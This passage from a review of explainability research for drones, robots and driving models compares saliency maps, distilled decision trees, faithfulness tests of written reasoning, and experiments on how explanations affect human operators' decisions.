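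The drone's developers used these readable values. They could replay the recorded sensor readings and motor commands through an updated model to see whether an estimation error had gone away, without flying again. An operator would need the values translated into something like "position uncertain, slowing down", and the paper does not test such a display.

### Good heat maps and bad flights

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) ran many more flights than He and colleagues and compared several kinds of network. They trained each one on recordings of a human pilot flying a drone toward targets in a forest. Each network then had to use only camera images to fly the drone to a red camping chair about 10 meters away and keep it within 2 meters of the chair for 10 seconds.

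The researchers were mainly interested in liquid networks, whose neurons change how quickly they respond depending on the input. The value *x* of such a neuron follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\Bigl[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I)\Bigr]x+f(x,I)\,A$$

Here *I* is the input, *τ* is a fixed time constant, *A* is a constant and *f* is a function that the network learns. The neuron's effective time constant is 1 divided by the term in square brackets. If *τ* is one second, the neuron reacts over about one second when *f* is 0, and over a fifth of a second when the input raises *f* to 4.

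The study tested two liquid designs, NCP and CfC, of which CfC is faster to compute. Each network ran on the drone and made 40 attempts at each of four sites. The lawn and patio were on a university campus and looked quite different from the forest. The patio also had other chairs, some of them red.

| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
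| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that CfC coped better with new surroundings. The evidence for liquid networks in general is weaker, because the LSTM, a standard network with memory, did slightly better than NCP on the lawn. CfC reached the chair in nine of ten flights from 20 meters, twice the training distance, but in only two of ten from 30 meters.

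To explain the difference, Chahine and colleagues made saliency maps with VisualBackProp. The maps for the liquid networks concentrated more on the chair from the start of the flight. The researchers take this as evidence that these networks had learned the task and ignored the scenery.

The VisualBackProp maps cover only each network's image layers, which pick out patterns in the picture. They do not cover the recurrent part, which keeps information from earlier frames and produces the command. In two of the flights shown in the paper, the LSTM's image layers detected the chair, but the drone still lost it. The researchers suggest that something else in the scene distracted the network, or that the recurrent part did not properly use the image layers' output.

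An operator who saw a bright patch on the chair would have expected the drone to fly there. The map may have been accurate about the image layers, but it left out the part of the network that chose the command. Similarly, training on artificially varied images improved the saliency maps of all the networks but did not make all of them fly reliably at new sites.

The researchers also changed the chair, which tests more directly what a network relies on. On the lawn, they turned it on its side and upside down, and in other flights they hid half of it behind a black curtain. CfC's success rate fell by about 10% when the chair was on its side and by about 30% when half of it was covered. The curtain had little effect on NCP, but its success rate fell by about 40% when the chair was on its side. The two liquid networks therefore probably rely on different features of the chair. A bright patch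 over the whole chair would not reveal this difference.

Chahine and colleagues trained on real flights, so their results concern the move from one real place to another. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, trained liquid networks in a simulator built with Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a realistic 3D scene from photographs. They report that networks trained only on simulated indoor flights could fly a real drone outdoors from one target to the next. This is good evidence about transferring a skill from simulation, but they did not test an explanation.

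### Editing the tree that drives a robot

*XAI-N* (Roth, Liang and Manocha, 2021) used VIPER to distill a navigation network into a decision tree, then used the tree to drive a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, among pedestrians.

As in the later *MSVIPER*, the researchers edited the tree to stop the robot from freezing in front of obstacles. If neither the robot nor the obstacle moves, the sensor readings stay the same, so the tree keeps choosing "stop". The repair works as follows:

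1. Software goes through every end point of the tree and selects those whose action is "stop".
2. From these, it keeps the end points whose conditions allow the obstacles to be standing still.
3. If most of the obstacles are on the right, it replaces "stop" with a left turn on the spot. Otherwise it chooses a right turn.

As the robot turns, its sensor readings change, and eventually the tree selects an action that gets it moving. To reduce swerving from side to side, the researchers ran the tree in simulation, found the parts that caused it and added gentler movements. This raised the number of available actions from six to ten. A third edit keeps the robot from blocking a person it is following.

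Roth and colleagues used software to find the tree's faulty end points, which is understandable because the tree takes 213 inputs. Their repairs depended more on a program being able to search the tree than on a person reading it.

The Jackal demonstration shows that an edited tree can drive a real robot. Measuring how much an edit helped is harder in a crowd because pedestrians never repeat their movements exactly, so the original tree would have faced a different scene.

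### An off-road robot that asks about unfamiliar ground

In a more recent off-road test, *AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) let an operator describe where a robot can go by entering terms such as "grass" or "bush" and giving each a weight from +1 (drivable) to −1 (not drivable). A network trained on images and text then scored how well each part of the camera image matched each term.

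Suppose one pixel scores 0.6 for grass, with a weight of +1, and 0.8 for bush, with a weight of −1. The weighted scores are +0.6 and −0.8. The system keeps the one with the larger absolute value, −0.8, so it marks the pixel as undrivable, and an operator can see that the word "bush" led to that result.

The system also measures how poorly the operator's words cover the scene. A pixel's uncertainty is 1 minus its highest score, so this pixel has an uncertainty of 0.2. A pixel on an abandoned drum might score only 0.1 for grass and 0.2 for bush, giving it an uncertainty of 0.8. If the average uncertainty in the area just ahead of the robot gets too high, the system calls the operator. It also calls when the whole scene looks unfamiliar and nothing similar is stored from earlier calls.

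Sahu and colleagues tested the system on a four-legged robot and a wheeled rover in several places, including a forest nursery in India with gravel, streams and dense bushes. In new surroundings it needed the operator's help with about 15% of frames, which fell to under 5% once it had stored enough examples. At 5%, a robot that checked one frame a second would need help three times a minute, which could still be a lot of work for the operator.

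The robot calls for help because it has come across something that the operator's words don't cover, which is an easy reason to understand. But the system can fail to call when it should. A ditch hidden under grass would score highly for "grass", so the system's uncertainty would be low and the map would show drivable ground. The terrain maps are not yet connected to the robots' navigation and control, so the trials tested the labels and the calls for help but not how well a robot drives with them.

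### The time an explanation takes

A person can use an explanation to intervene only if it arrives early enough. At 21 m/s, the racing drone's top speed, even short delays cover a lot of ground:

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 21 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| *SkyDreamer*'s mask and policy calculations | 4.3 ms | 9 cm |
| Interval between camera frames | 11 ms | 23 cm |
| Image and motor delays assumed in its training | 44 ms | 92 cm |
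| An explanation that takes 0.1 seconds | 100 ms | 2.1 m |
| An operator reading for two seconds | 2,000 ms | 42 m |

The mask takes 3 of the 4.3 milliseconds and the policy takes 1.3, measured on an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a small computer that the drone carries. The parts listed under the policy time are the encoder, the memory and the actor, but not the decoder, which produces the readable estimates.

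Measured times for producing an explanation on board are hard to find. He and colleagues' controller could run 60 times a second on an older and much slower computer, the Jetson Nano, while PX4's conventional obstacle avoidance reached only 10. They don't report how long their explanations take, but each needs only one pass through the network, so their claim to produce them in real time is plausible. The controller uses about 17 of the 100 milliseconds between commands, which leaves about 83 for an explanation. A masking method can take three minutes, during which a drone flying at 21 m/s would cover almost 4 kilometers.

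The computer can send the motor command before it works out the explanation, so a slow explanation doesn't have to slow the drone down. But the explanation then describes a place the drone has already left. On *SkyDreamer*'s small tracks, a lap took between three and four seconds, so an operator who read for two seconds would miss at least half of it. No operator could approve or reject single maneuvers at that pace. The decoded estimates would be more useful to a program that checks for abnormal values, or to an engineer after landing.

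Some systems do the slow work before a decision is needed. Hickling and colleagues describe COGLE, which plans drone supply flights in mountains and explains each route before the drone takes it, so the operator can still change the plan. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) reduces the delay in the robot's own reasoning. A slow large language model first supervises the robot and decides how to recover from failures. A decision tree learns from those decisions and then works without the language model. The tree chose correctly in 18 or 19 of 20 staged layouts that it had not trained on. This was no better than hand-written rules, although the robot reached its goal about a tenth sooner.

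Ground vehicles usually have more time than drones, but they still need enough warning. Sahu and colleagues swapped the areas that two robots checked for unknown objects. When an all-terrain vehicle used the small area meant for the four-legged robot, it detected a drum too late to avoid it. With the larger area, the four-legged robot called the operator about a rock that was not in its way. If a vehicle travels at 5 m/s and the operator needs two seconds to read a message and one to respond, the vehicle covers 15 meters before it begins to brake. The system has to detect an obstacle from farther away than that, or stop the vehicle first and explain afterwards.

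## Tests of whether explanations match what the system computed

A drone can fly safely past a tree even if the accompanying heat map misrepresents what its network computed. Testing an explanation requires changing something and checking for the result the explanation predicts. Researchers have replaced the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, scrambled the network's weights, and rearranged the scene in front of the camera.

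### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test replaces the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* applies such a test to SHAP scores for alerts about attacks on drones:

$$\Delta_k=p_y(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\bigl[p_y(x_{S_k\leftarrow\tilde x_{S_k}})\bigr]$$

Here *p_y(x)* is the probability the classifier gives to its original answer *y*, *S_k* is the set of the *k* top-ranked features, and *x̃* contains replacement values drawn from the training data. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure of a replay attack. If replacing the top feature lowers that to 60% on average, and replacing the top two lowers it to 40%, the drops are 0.3 and 0.5. The study averages the drops from replacing the top one, two, three, four and five features.

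A large drop in confidence proves little by itself, because covering any part of an image can lower a network's confidence. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the average effect of random masks. It studies policies that move through simulated buildings by following instructions such as "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television." The table gives the results for one policy on two sets of instructions, R2R and RxR. "Drop" is the loss of confidence in the chosen action beyond what random masks cause, and "precision" is how closely the highlighted area matches things relevant to the instruction.

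| Method | R2R drop | R2R precision | RxR drop | RxR precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.5 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 7.0 |
| TAM | 14.9 | 7.1 | 23.3 | 6.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.7 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| Yao and colleagues | 32.0 | 43.7 | 28.5 | 42.4 |

Only the drop measures faithfulness. Precision is closer to a measure of plausibility, because a policy might steer by a door frame that the instruction never mentions. On R2R, Grad-CAM's precision is five times TAM's, but its drop is only about a fifth larger. The new method clearly performs best on R2R, but on RxR it is only slightly better than Grad-CAM at identifying what the policy used.

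Yao and colleagues also found that older methods produced nearly the same map before and after the robot passed the pool table. They treat this as a fault in the methods, but the maps could be partly accurate if the policy keeps responding to the table after the robot has passed it.

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) masked the top-ranked image regions while a simulated robot arm carried out its task, reselecting them for each batch of actions. This shows how masking affects where the robot ends up, which covering part of one image doesn't. The control masked random regions of the same size. The reverse test, insertion, kept only the top-ranked regions. The paper's method beat the random control in both sets of tasks. It beat a simpler method based on attention weights throughout most of one set, but in the other only when more than half of the image remained visible.

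An explanation that passes the test has identified inputs the network depends on more than other inputs of the same size, but it may still be wrong about how the network uses them.

### What counts as a missing input

Deletion tests and SHAP scores both depend on what replaces a removed input. In the earlier example, an obstacle and a heading error together slowed a drone from 3.7 to 1.3 m/s, and the obstacle's SHAP score was −2.0 relative to a reference scene that had neither.

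Suppose the engineer picks a reference scene that already contains the obstacle, perhaps because trees are in view in nearly all the recorded flights. "Removing" the obstacle then replaces it with an identical one. The command doesn't change, so the obstacle's score falls to zero.

| Reference scene | Speed in that scene | Obstacle's score | Heading error's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.7 m/s | −2.0 | −0.4 |
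| Heading error only | 3.1 m/s | −1.8 | 0 |
| Obstacle only | 1.5 m/s | 0 | −0.2 |

In every row, the scores add up exactly to the difference between the reference speed and 1.3 m/s, so checking the sum cannot identify a badly chosen reference.

All three rows are correct, but each uses a different reference case. The first explains why the drone is slower than it would be in open air with the goal straight ahead, and the last explains why it is slower than it would be facing the same obstacle with the goal straight ahead. An operator who sees "obstacle: 0" without the reference case would reasonably conclude that the drone had not reacted to the obstacle.

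A deletion test can have the same blind spot. If it fills the gap from the same reference scene, deleting the obstacle also changes nothing, and the test appears to confirm the score of zero.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a bird might be labeled "truck", and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. A map that looks the same after either change cannot help anyone debug the original network.

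Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, did not. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that finds outlines in any picture.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The bee-inspired drone study reported no such check, so the column edges it highlighted may not reflect what its network computed either.

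A map that changes with the weights can still be wrong, so passing does not show that the explanation is correct. A failure is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. An engineer should therefore run the check on the vehicle's own network and images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to object detectors, the kind of network that many drones carry.

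### Moving things in the scene

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about the behavior of agents that learn to act. These claims rested on saliency maps and appeared in 11 of the papers. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

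They then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents playing Atari games. They changed the state of the game, so that the game rendered a normal image, instead of covering pixels.

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The map lit up at a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent aimed for gaps. When the researchers moved the wall sideways, the bright patch did not reliably follow the gap.
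- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was bright. Changing it at random made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on it. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly.
- Also in Amidar, nearby enemies seemed brighter than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

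The second case is the most worrying for anyone reading a heat map during a flight, because the map barely changed while the behavior got worse. Newer methods may do better. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), a study of robot policies, intervention-based maps tracked changes in the robot's actions more closely than attention maps did.

Changing the scene is the strongest of these tests because the vehicle could encounter the altered scene in real use. It also takes the most work, since each experiment can settle only one claim about one object. Outside a simulator, someone also has to move the object, as Chahine and colleagues did when they turned their red chair upside down.

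### Readable values that do little of the work

The same question applies to networks designed to be readable. *SkyDreamer*'s decoder could report the racing drone's position accurately even if the network didn't use that position to compute the motor commands. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap between explanation and computation in a simulated aircraft that follows another through maneuvers. The networks label each moment in pilots' terms, as "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" and as "climb" or "dive", and compute the pitch and roll commands from the internal values behind those labels.

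An existing design, CW-Net, assigned the labels correctly 91% of the time for pursuit and 98% for climbing and diving. The researchers then swapped each concept's internal values between similar moments and recorded how much the commands changed. The concepts that were supposed to be active accounted for only 50% of the effect. Two of the four concepts are always active, so 50% is what one would expect if the labels were unrelated to each concept's influence on the commands. The display could correctly read "climb" while the values behind "dive" strongly influenced the command.

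A new design, trained so that inactive concepts have no effect, raised the active share to 94.5% with nearly the same control error. Most of the gain came from the network's structure, which reached 88% without the special training. The improvement depends on good labels. In a separate experiment, corrupting 10% of the labels cut the active share from 97% to 72% but hardly changed label accuracy, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

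### Drones that write out their reasons

Some recent models write a short explanation before they move. Unlike a heat map, the text can in principle be part of the decision, because the model can read its own words before it chooses an action. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FreeFly-Thinking*, built such a model for drones that follow spoken-style instructions through a simulated city. At each step:

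1. The model receives the instruction, the current camera image, three earlier images and the drone's past actions.
2. A language branch writes a rationale that names the stage of the flight and visible landmarks, followed by an action such as "turn left".
3. A waypoint branch reads the network's internal values at three marker positions after the text. It outputs the next three positions and headings.

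Since the markers come after the text, the waypoints could depend on the rationale. But the internal values also carry information from the images, so the network can compute a waypoint without using the rationale. The training data does not discourage this, because a larger model wrote the example rationales for actions that were already in the data.

The model first learns to copy the example texts and flight paths, then trains by reinforcement learning with four rewards. Two are for using the correct output format and for writing an action that matches the expert's. For the third, a separate model judges whether the rationale mentions the right landmarks and stage of the flight. The fourth favors slightly longer rationales but penalizes very long ones. None of the rewards tests whether a different rationale would have produced a different waypoint, and reinforcement learning updates only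 the language part of the model.

The researchers evaluated both branches on 192 new routes, counting a flight as successful if it ended within 20 meters of the destination:

| Training | Success, written actions | Success, waypoints | Average final error, waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationales | 27.2% | 11.0% | 31.8 m |
| With rationales | 27.6% | 13.1% | 28.0 m |
| With rationales, then reinforcement | 30.4% | 9.6% | 35.1 m |

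Zhou and colleagues take the rise from 11.0% to 13.1% as confirmation that reasoning improves flight, but the difference is only about four routes. It also wouldn't show that the text steers the drone, because learning to write rationales may simply give the network better internal values. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps robots mainly in this way, by shaping what they learn.

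The last row shows that reinforcement improved the written actions but made the waypoints worse, a trade-off the researchers say they expected. A person reading the improved text would not have known from it that the flight path had got worse.

*Think Like a Pilot* (2026), another drone navigation project, uses a language model to judge whether the drone's written status means the same as a reference sentence. This comparison can catch a wrong landmark, but it cannot show whether the status influenced the flight.

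### Editing the reasons and watching the path

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) write that full faithfulness would require the vehicle to turn right if someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning. The camera image could not restore the original plan by another route. They distinguish this from reasoning that only improves performance.

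The most thorough experiments of this kind concern cars. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text that four driving models had written, then had each model plan a path from its edited text and the same images. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, or rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". As a control, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

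The table shows the average change in the path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. AutoVLA appears twice because it ran on two datasets.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| ORION | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% |
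| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to meaning, but rewriting the decision in its text moves its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, though, and the smaller shift can still matter on a road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 meters farther than a paraphrase did.

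Deleting the reasoning text had almost no effect on Alpamayo-1.5. The model can work without reasoning text but can still be misled by it, so the deletion test alone would wrongly suggest that the reasoning is irrelevant.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its explanation. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of the 202 DriveLM scenes where the explanation described a move to the left or right. They matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than a coin toss. Some of the mismatches may come from the measurement, which uses the side on which the path ends. If the explanation described a move left around a truck and the car made that move on a road that bends right, it would count as a mismatch.

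Even so, agreement between words and motion is poor evidence that the words caused the motion. AutoVLA's text agrees with its motion but has little influence over it, probably because both follow from the same images and driving instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its motion more but agrees with it less. Foutter and colleagues state formally that agreement at every step is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

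Robot arms show a similar pattern. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) edited the written reasoning of a policy whose training was meant to tie its actions to that reasoning. Removing the text changed 18.6% of gripper commands, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%. Reversing the stated choice of action changed 18.8%, less than gibberish did, and moved the arm's approach by only 0.1 mm on average.

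More training does not necessarily improve a model's reasoning. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving scenes. The predicted paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model with an extra reward for reasoning that fits the scene, its own earlier steps and the final path. Its consistency score was 4% higher than that of a model trained only to match words to motion, and it responded more to unusual altered scenes. This is promising, but the reward again measures agreement, so a model could earn it by describing a decision it had reached some other way.

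Correct answers about a scene do not guarantee a correct path either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. The models' scores on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths they planned for the altered scenes.

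Comparable editing experiments on drones are hard to find, but FreeFly-Thinking would be suitable for one. A researcher could change "turn left at the tower" to "turn right at the tower", keep the images the same and see whether the waypoints change.

### Explanations as leads for an engineer

One defense of imperfect explanations is that an engineer looking for faults doesn't need them to be right every time. Atrey and colleagues accept a version of this, recommending saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to be tested by other means.

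Heat maps can help engineers find faults even if some of the maps are wrong. Suppose a drone has crashed in 20 simulated flights, and in 12 of them the heat map is brightest on a streak of glare. The engineer reruns those 12 with the glare removed, and the drone survives nine. The maps may have been wrong about the other three, but the engineer has found a real fault, and the extra reruns took little computing time. Written reasons can also provide leads. When Manalu and colleagues erased a key object from the camera images, it no longer appeared in the models' written reasons. The text may therefore be a fair guide to what a model has detected, even when it doesn't reliably explain why the car turned.

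The defense holds when the engineer can test each lead with little effort and a false lead does little harm. The method's output must also depend on what the network has learned, because maps that stay the same when the network's weights are randomized would point the engineer to the same edges whatever the fault.

Explanation methods fail when someone treats the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. A method that finds half of a network's faults helps the person fixing them, but a certifier who sees clean heat maps learns nothing about the other half. An investigator can test a suggested cause only by rerunning the recorded decision with that cause removed. An operator cannot do this during a flight. Fluent text can also make a wrong explanation more persuasive.

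## Experiments with human operators

An operator can ignore or misread a faithful explanation, so a test of faithfulness does not show whether the explanation helps anyone. Operators rely on the delivery drone appropriately if they overrule it when the cable it detects is only glare, but not when the cable is real. To test whether an explanation improves these decisions, researchers need a system that is sometimes wrong, a record of what people decided, and a comparison group that saw no explanation.

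*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) describes a general lack of explainability research with human users in realistic settings. Several of the unmanned-vehicle experiments that do involve people mainly measure how well participants say they understood the system, which is much easier than measuring whether they made good decisions with it.

### The agent-transparency model

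Much of the military research uses a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. An agent here is software that recommends or carries out actions, and its transparency is how much the display reveals about them. Situation awareness is a term from human-factors research. It means perceiving what is going on, understanding why, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model asks the display to give the operator the same three things about the agent, and designers can add how certain the agent is:

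| What the display shows | Example from the delivery drone |
|---|---|
| What the vehicle is doing | Turning left, leaving the route |
| Why | Cable detected 40 meters ahead |
| What it expects to happen | Back on the route in 15 seconds |
| How sure it is | 60% confident that the object is a cable |

The last row, which gives the detector's confidence as 60%, matters most when the drone is wrong. If the drone has mistaken glare for a cable, the first three rows still make its detour look sensible. The 60% gives the operator a reason to check the video, provided that the detector's confidence is lower for glare than for cables.

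The model covers what information to display but not how to obtain it. When the agent is simulated, researchers can write its reasons themselves and make sure they are correct. If such a display helps people, the experiment shows that correct reasons are useful, but a heat map or a language model's text may not supply them.

### Choosing between plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants use a computer to command a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. A participant who always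 accepted the first choice would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. They took no longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that greater transparency required more time and effort from people. Every participant worked at all three transparency levels, so differences between people cannot explain these results.

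However, the agent made the kind of mistakes that showing its reasons can expose. For example, if it recommends the fastest boat but the operator knows that the commander wants a quiet approach, a display that shows speed as the main reason reveals the mismatch immediately. An operator watching the delivery drone has no outside knowledge about the supposed cable and would have to find the mistake in the camera image.

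The rise in trust is also harder to interpret than the rise in performance. The agent was wrong in three of eight missions at every level of transparency, so it had not become more trustworthy. People may have trusted it more because they could now tell when to ignore it, which would be a good reason, or because it seemed more competent.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a base-defense task in which a simulated agent again helped people manage a team of different vehicles. They examined response time, workload and trust calibration (how well a person's trust matches what the agent can do). *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes user tests of two displays based on the SAT model, one for managing a vehicle team and one for infantry working with a ground robot. It reports that as transparency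 increased, the human and the agent performed better together and people's trust became more appropriate.

In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* warns that showing uncertainty may even reduce trust and usability. People ought to trust an agent less when they learn that it is uncertain, so neither result necessarily means the display is at fault. But a developer who chose between displays by asking users which one they liked could easily drop the uncertainty information, which may be the most useful part.

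A fairly small group of researchers ran these experiments. Rupp, Chen and Barnes, for example, worked on both the 2016 and the 2020 study. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* tested transparency in the control of an industrial plant. Transparency helped in two experiments, where the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment, in which the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays, did not reproduce the benefit. An autonomous drone seems closer to the third case, because it carries out a sequence of actions that the operator did not choose one by one.

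The COGLE project gave people a harder decision. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, asked users to judge which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a supply mission in simulated mountains. The risk depended on the terrain, the flight decisions and the goals of the mission, and both drones had weaknesses. COGLE produced three kinds of explanation:

- "What" explanations were short texts that compared what each drone did on the mission.
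- "Why" explanations traced the difference to what each drone was competent to do. The researchers worked out these competencies by running experiments with counterfactuals.
- "Where" explanations marked the risks on a map, to help users read the flight plans.

For one mission, the text might say that one drone flew around a ridge while the other crossed it, and that only the second had learned to fly over high ground. The map would mark the ridge.

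The user study tested whether explanations helped participants learn to pick the better drone by themselves. Participants saw the explanations only after they had made their choice, and the explanations had only a small effect on this learning. The test was demanding because people had to draw general lessons from a handful of missions, each with a different mixture of peaks, routes and goals. Explanations can still help people with the current mission even if they don't teach them how the drones tend to behave.

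Stefik and colleagues came to the same view and suggest showing explanations before the decision. They based this suggestion on their reflections on the study and did not compare the two timings. Showing explanations first also adds the risk that a person will read the system's reasons and simply adopt its answer.

### When several drones report at once

An operator who supervises ten drones may receive ten explanations at once. In *Human-agent Explainability* (2020), Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues tested whether filtering the explanations would help. They showed 27 university students a simulation of drones delivering packages. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw every explanation the drones sent, and eight saw only those to which the drones had assigned a priority at or above a fixed threshold.

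Students who had seen explanations rated their own understanding significantly higher than those who had not, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3. The effect of filtering was less clear. Students who saw every message were more inclined than those who saw filtered messages to think that one viewing was enough to understand the simulation, with a median of 4 against 3, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the busiest part, with ten drones and 16 packages, they also agreed more that the explanation had too many details.

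People who received more text noticed that there was more of it, but no question tested whether they had understood less. The results therefore do not establish the researchers' conclusion that people need filtering to understand what is happening in busy scenes.

*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, a follow-up, did include such questions. Ninety online volunteers, in three groups of 30, watched similar deliveries. One group had the fixed filter, and the other two had a filter that adapted to the number of messages waiting. One of these two groups also received contrastive explanations, which give the reason a drone did one thing instead of another. For example, volunteers might read that a drone was flying to package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone had already delivered package 1.

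The last sequence was hectic. In 95 seconds, ten drones had 27 packages to deliver and nine things went wrong, or roughly one every ten seconds. Afterwards, the volunteers estimated how many packages the drones had delivered and how many problems had occurred in all the sequences together:

| Explanations | Average estimate of packages (correct answer: 30) | Average estimate of problems (correct answer: 12) |
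|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | 15.0 | 3.3 |
| Adaptive filter | 20.1 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive filter with contrastive explanations | 24.1 | 7.9 |

The last group also rated its understanding higher than the fixed-filter group did. But its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other adaptive group, so the contrastive wording may have added little. Its average estimate still missed a third of the problems. Mualla and colleagues observe that participants tended to overestimate their understanding, which is a good reason to distrust the ratings in the earlier study too.

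None of the explanations increased trust. The researchers suspect that trust takes longer to develop than one short experiment allows. Pilots who fly with the same system for years have more time to develop it than volunteers watching a video.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, participants imagined themselves as firefighters or other emergency responders supervising drones that were looking for a missing person. When 26 students tried an early version of the display, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

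The researchers then redesigned the display. A short label beside each drone on the map now gave an event and the drone's response, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. A larger box with more detail and camera frames appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a set threshold.

In the main study, 78 online crowd workers each watched one recorded mission of about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, watched all five missions. Each recording stopped after a drone gave an explanation, and the participants then described what was happening. They could not rewind, ask the drone a question or take control.

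When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the crowd workers who saw the short labels understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed boxes. The difference is suggestive at best, since it comes to around three people out of the average of about 16 who watched each mission. The workers' comments are consistent with this result, and their most common complaint was that everything happened too fast. One experienced participant had time to read the details for only one drone.

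Participants could correctly report roughly four details of a mission, regardless of how many events it contained. The researchers therefore recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information and prioritizing anything that could endanger the mission. Operators can still notice an alarm that requires action. In a mission with a mechanical failure, a blinking controller icon signaled that manual control was needed, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

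Mistakes by the drones were much harder to notice. In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most crowd workers (87.5%) knew what the drone was doing, but on average they got only 23% of the actual situation right, compared with 62.5% in a mission where a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person on the ground.

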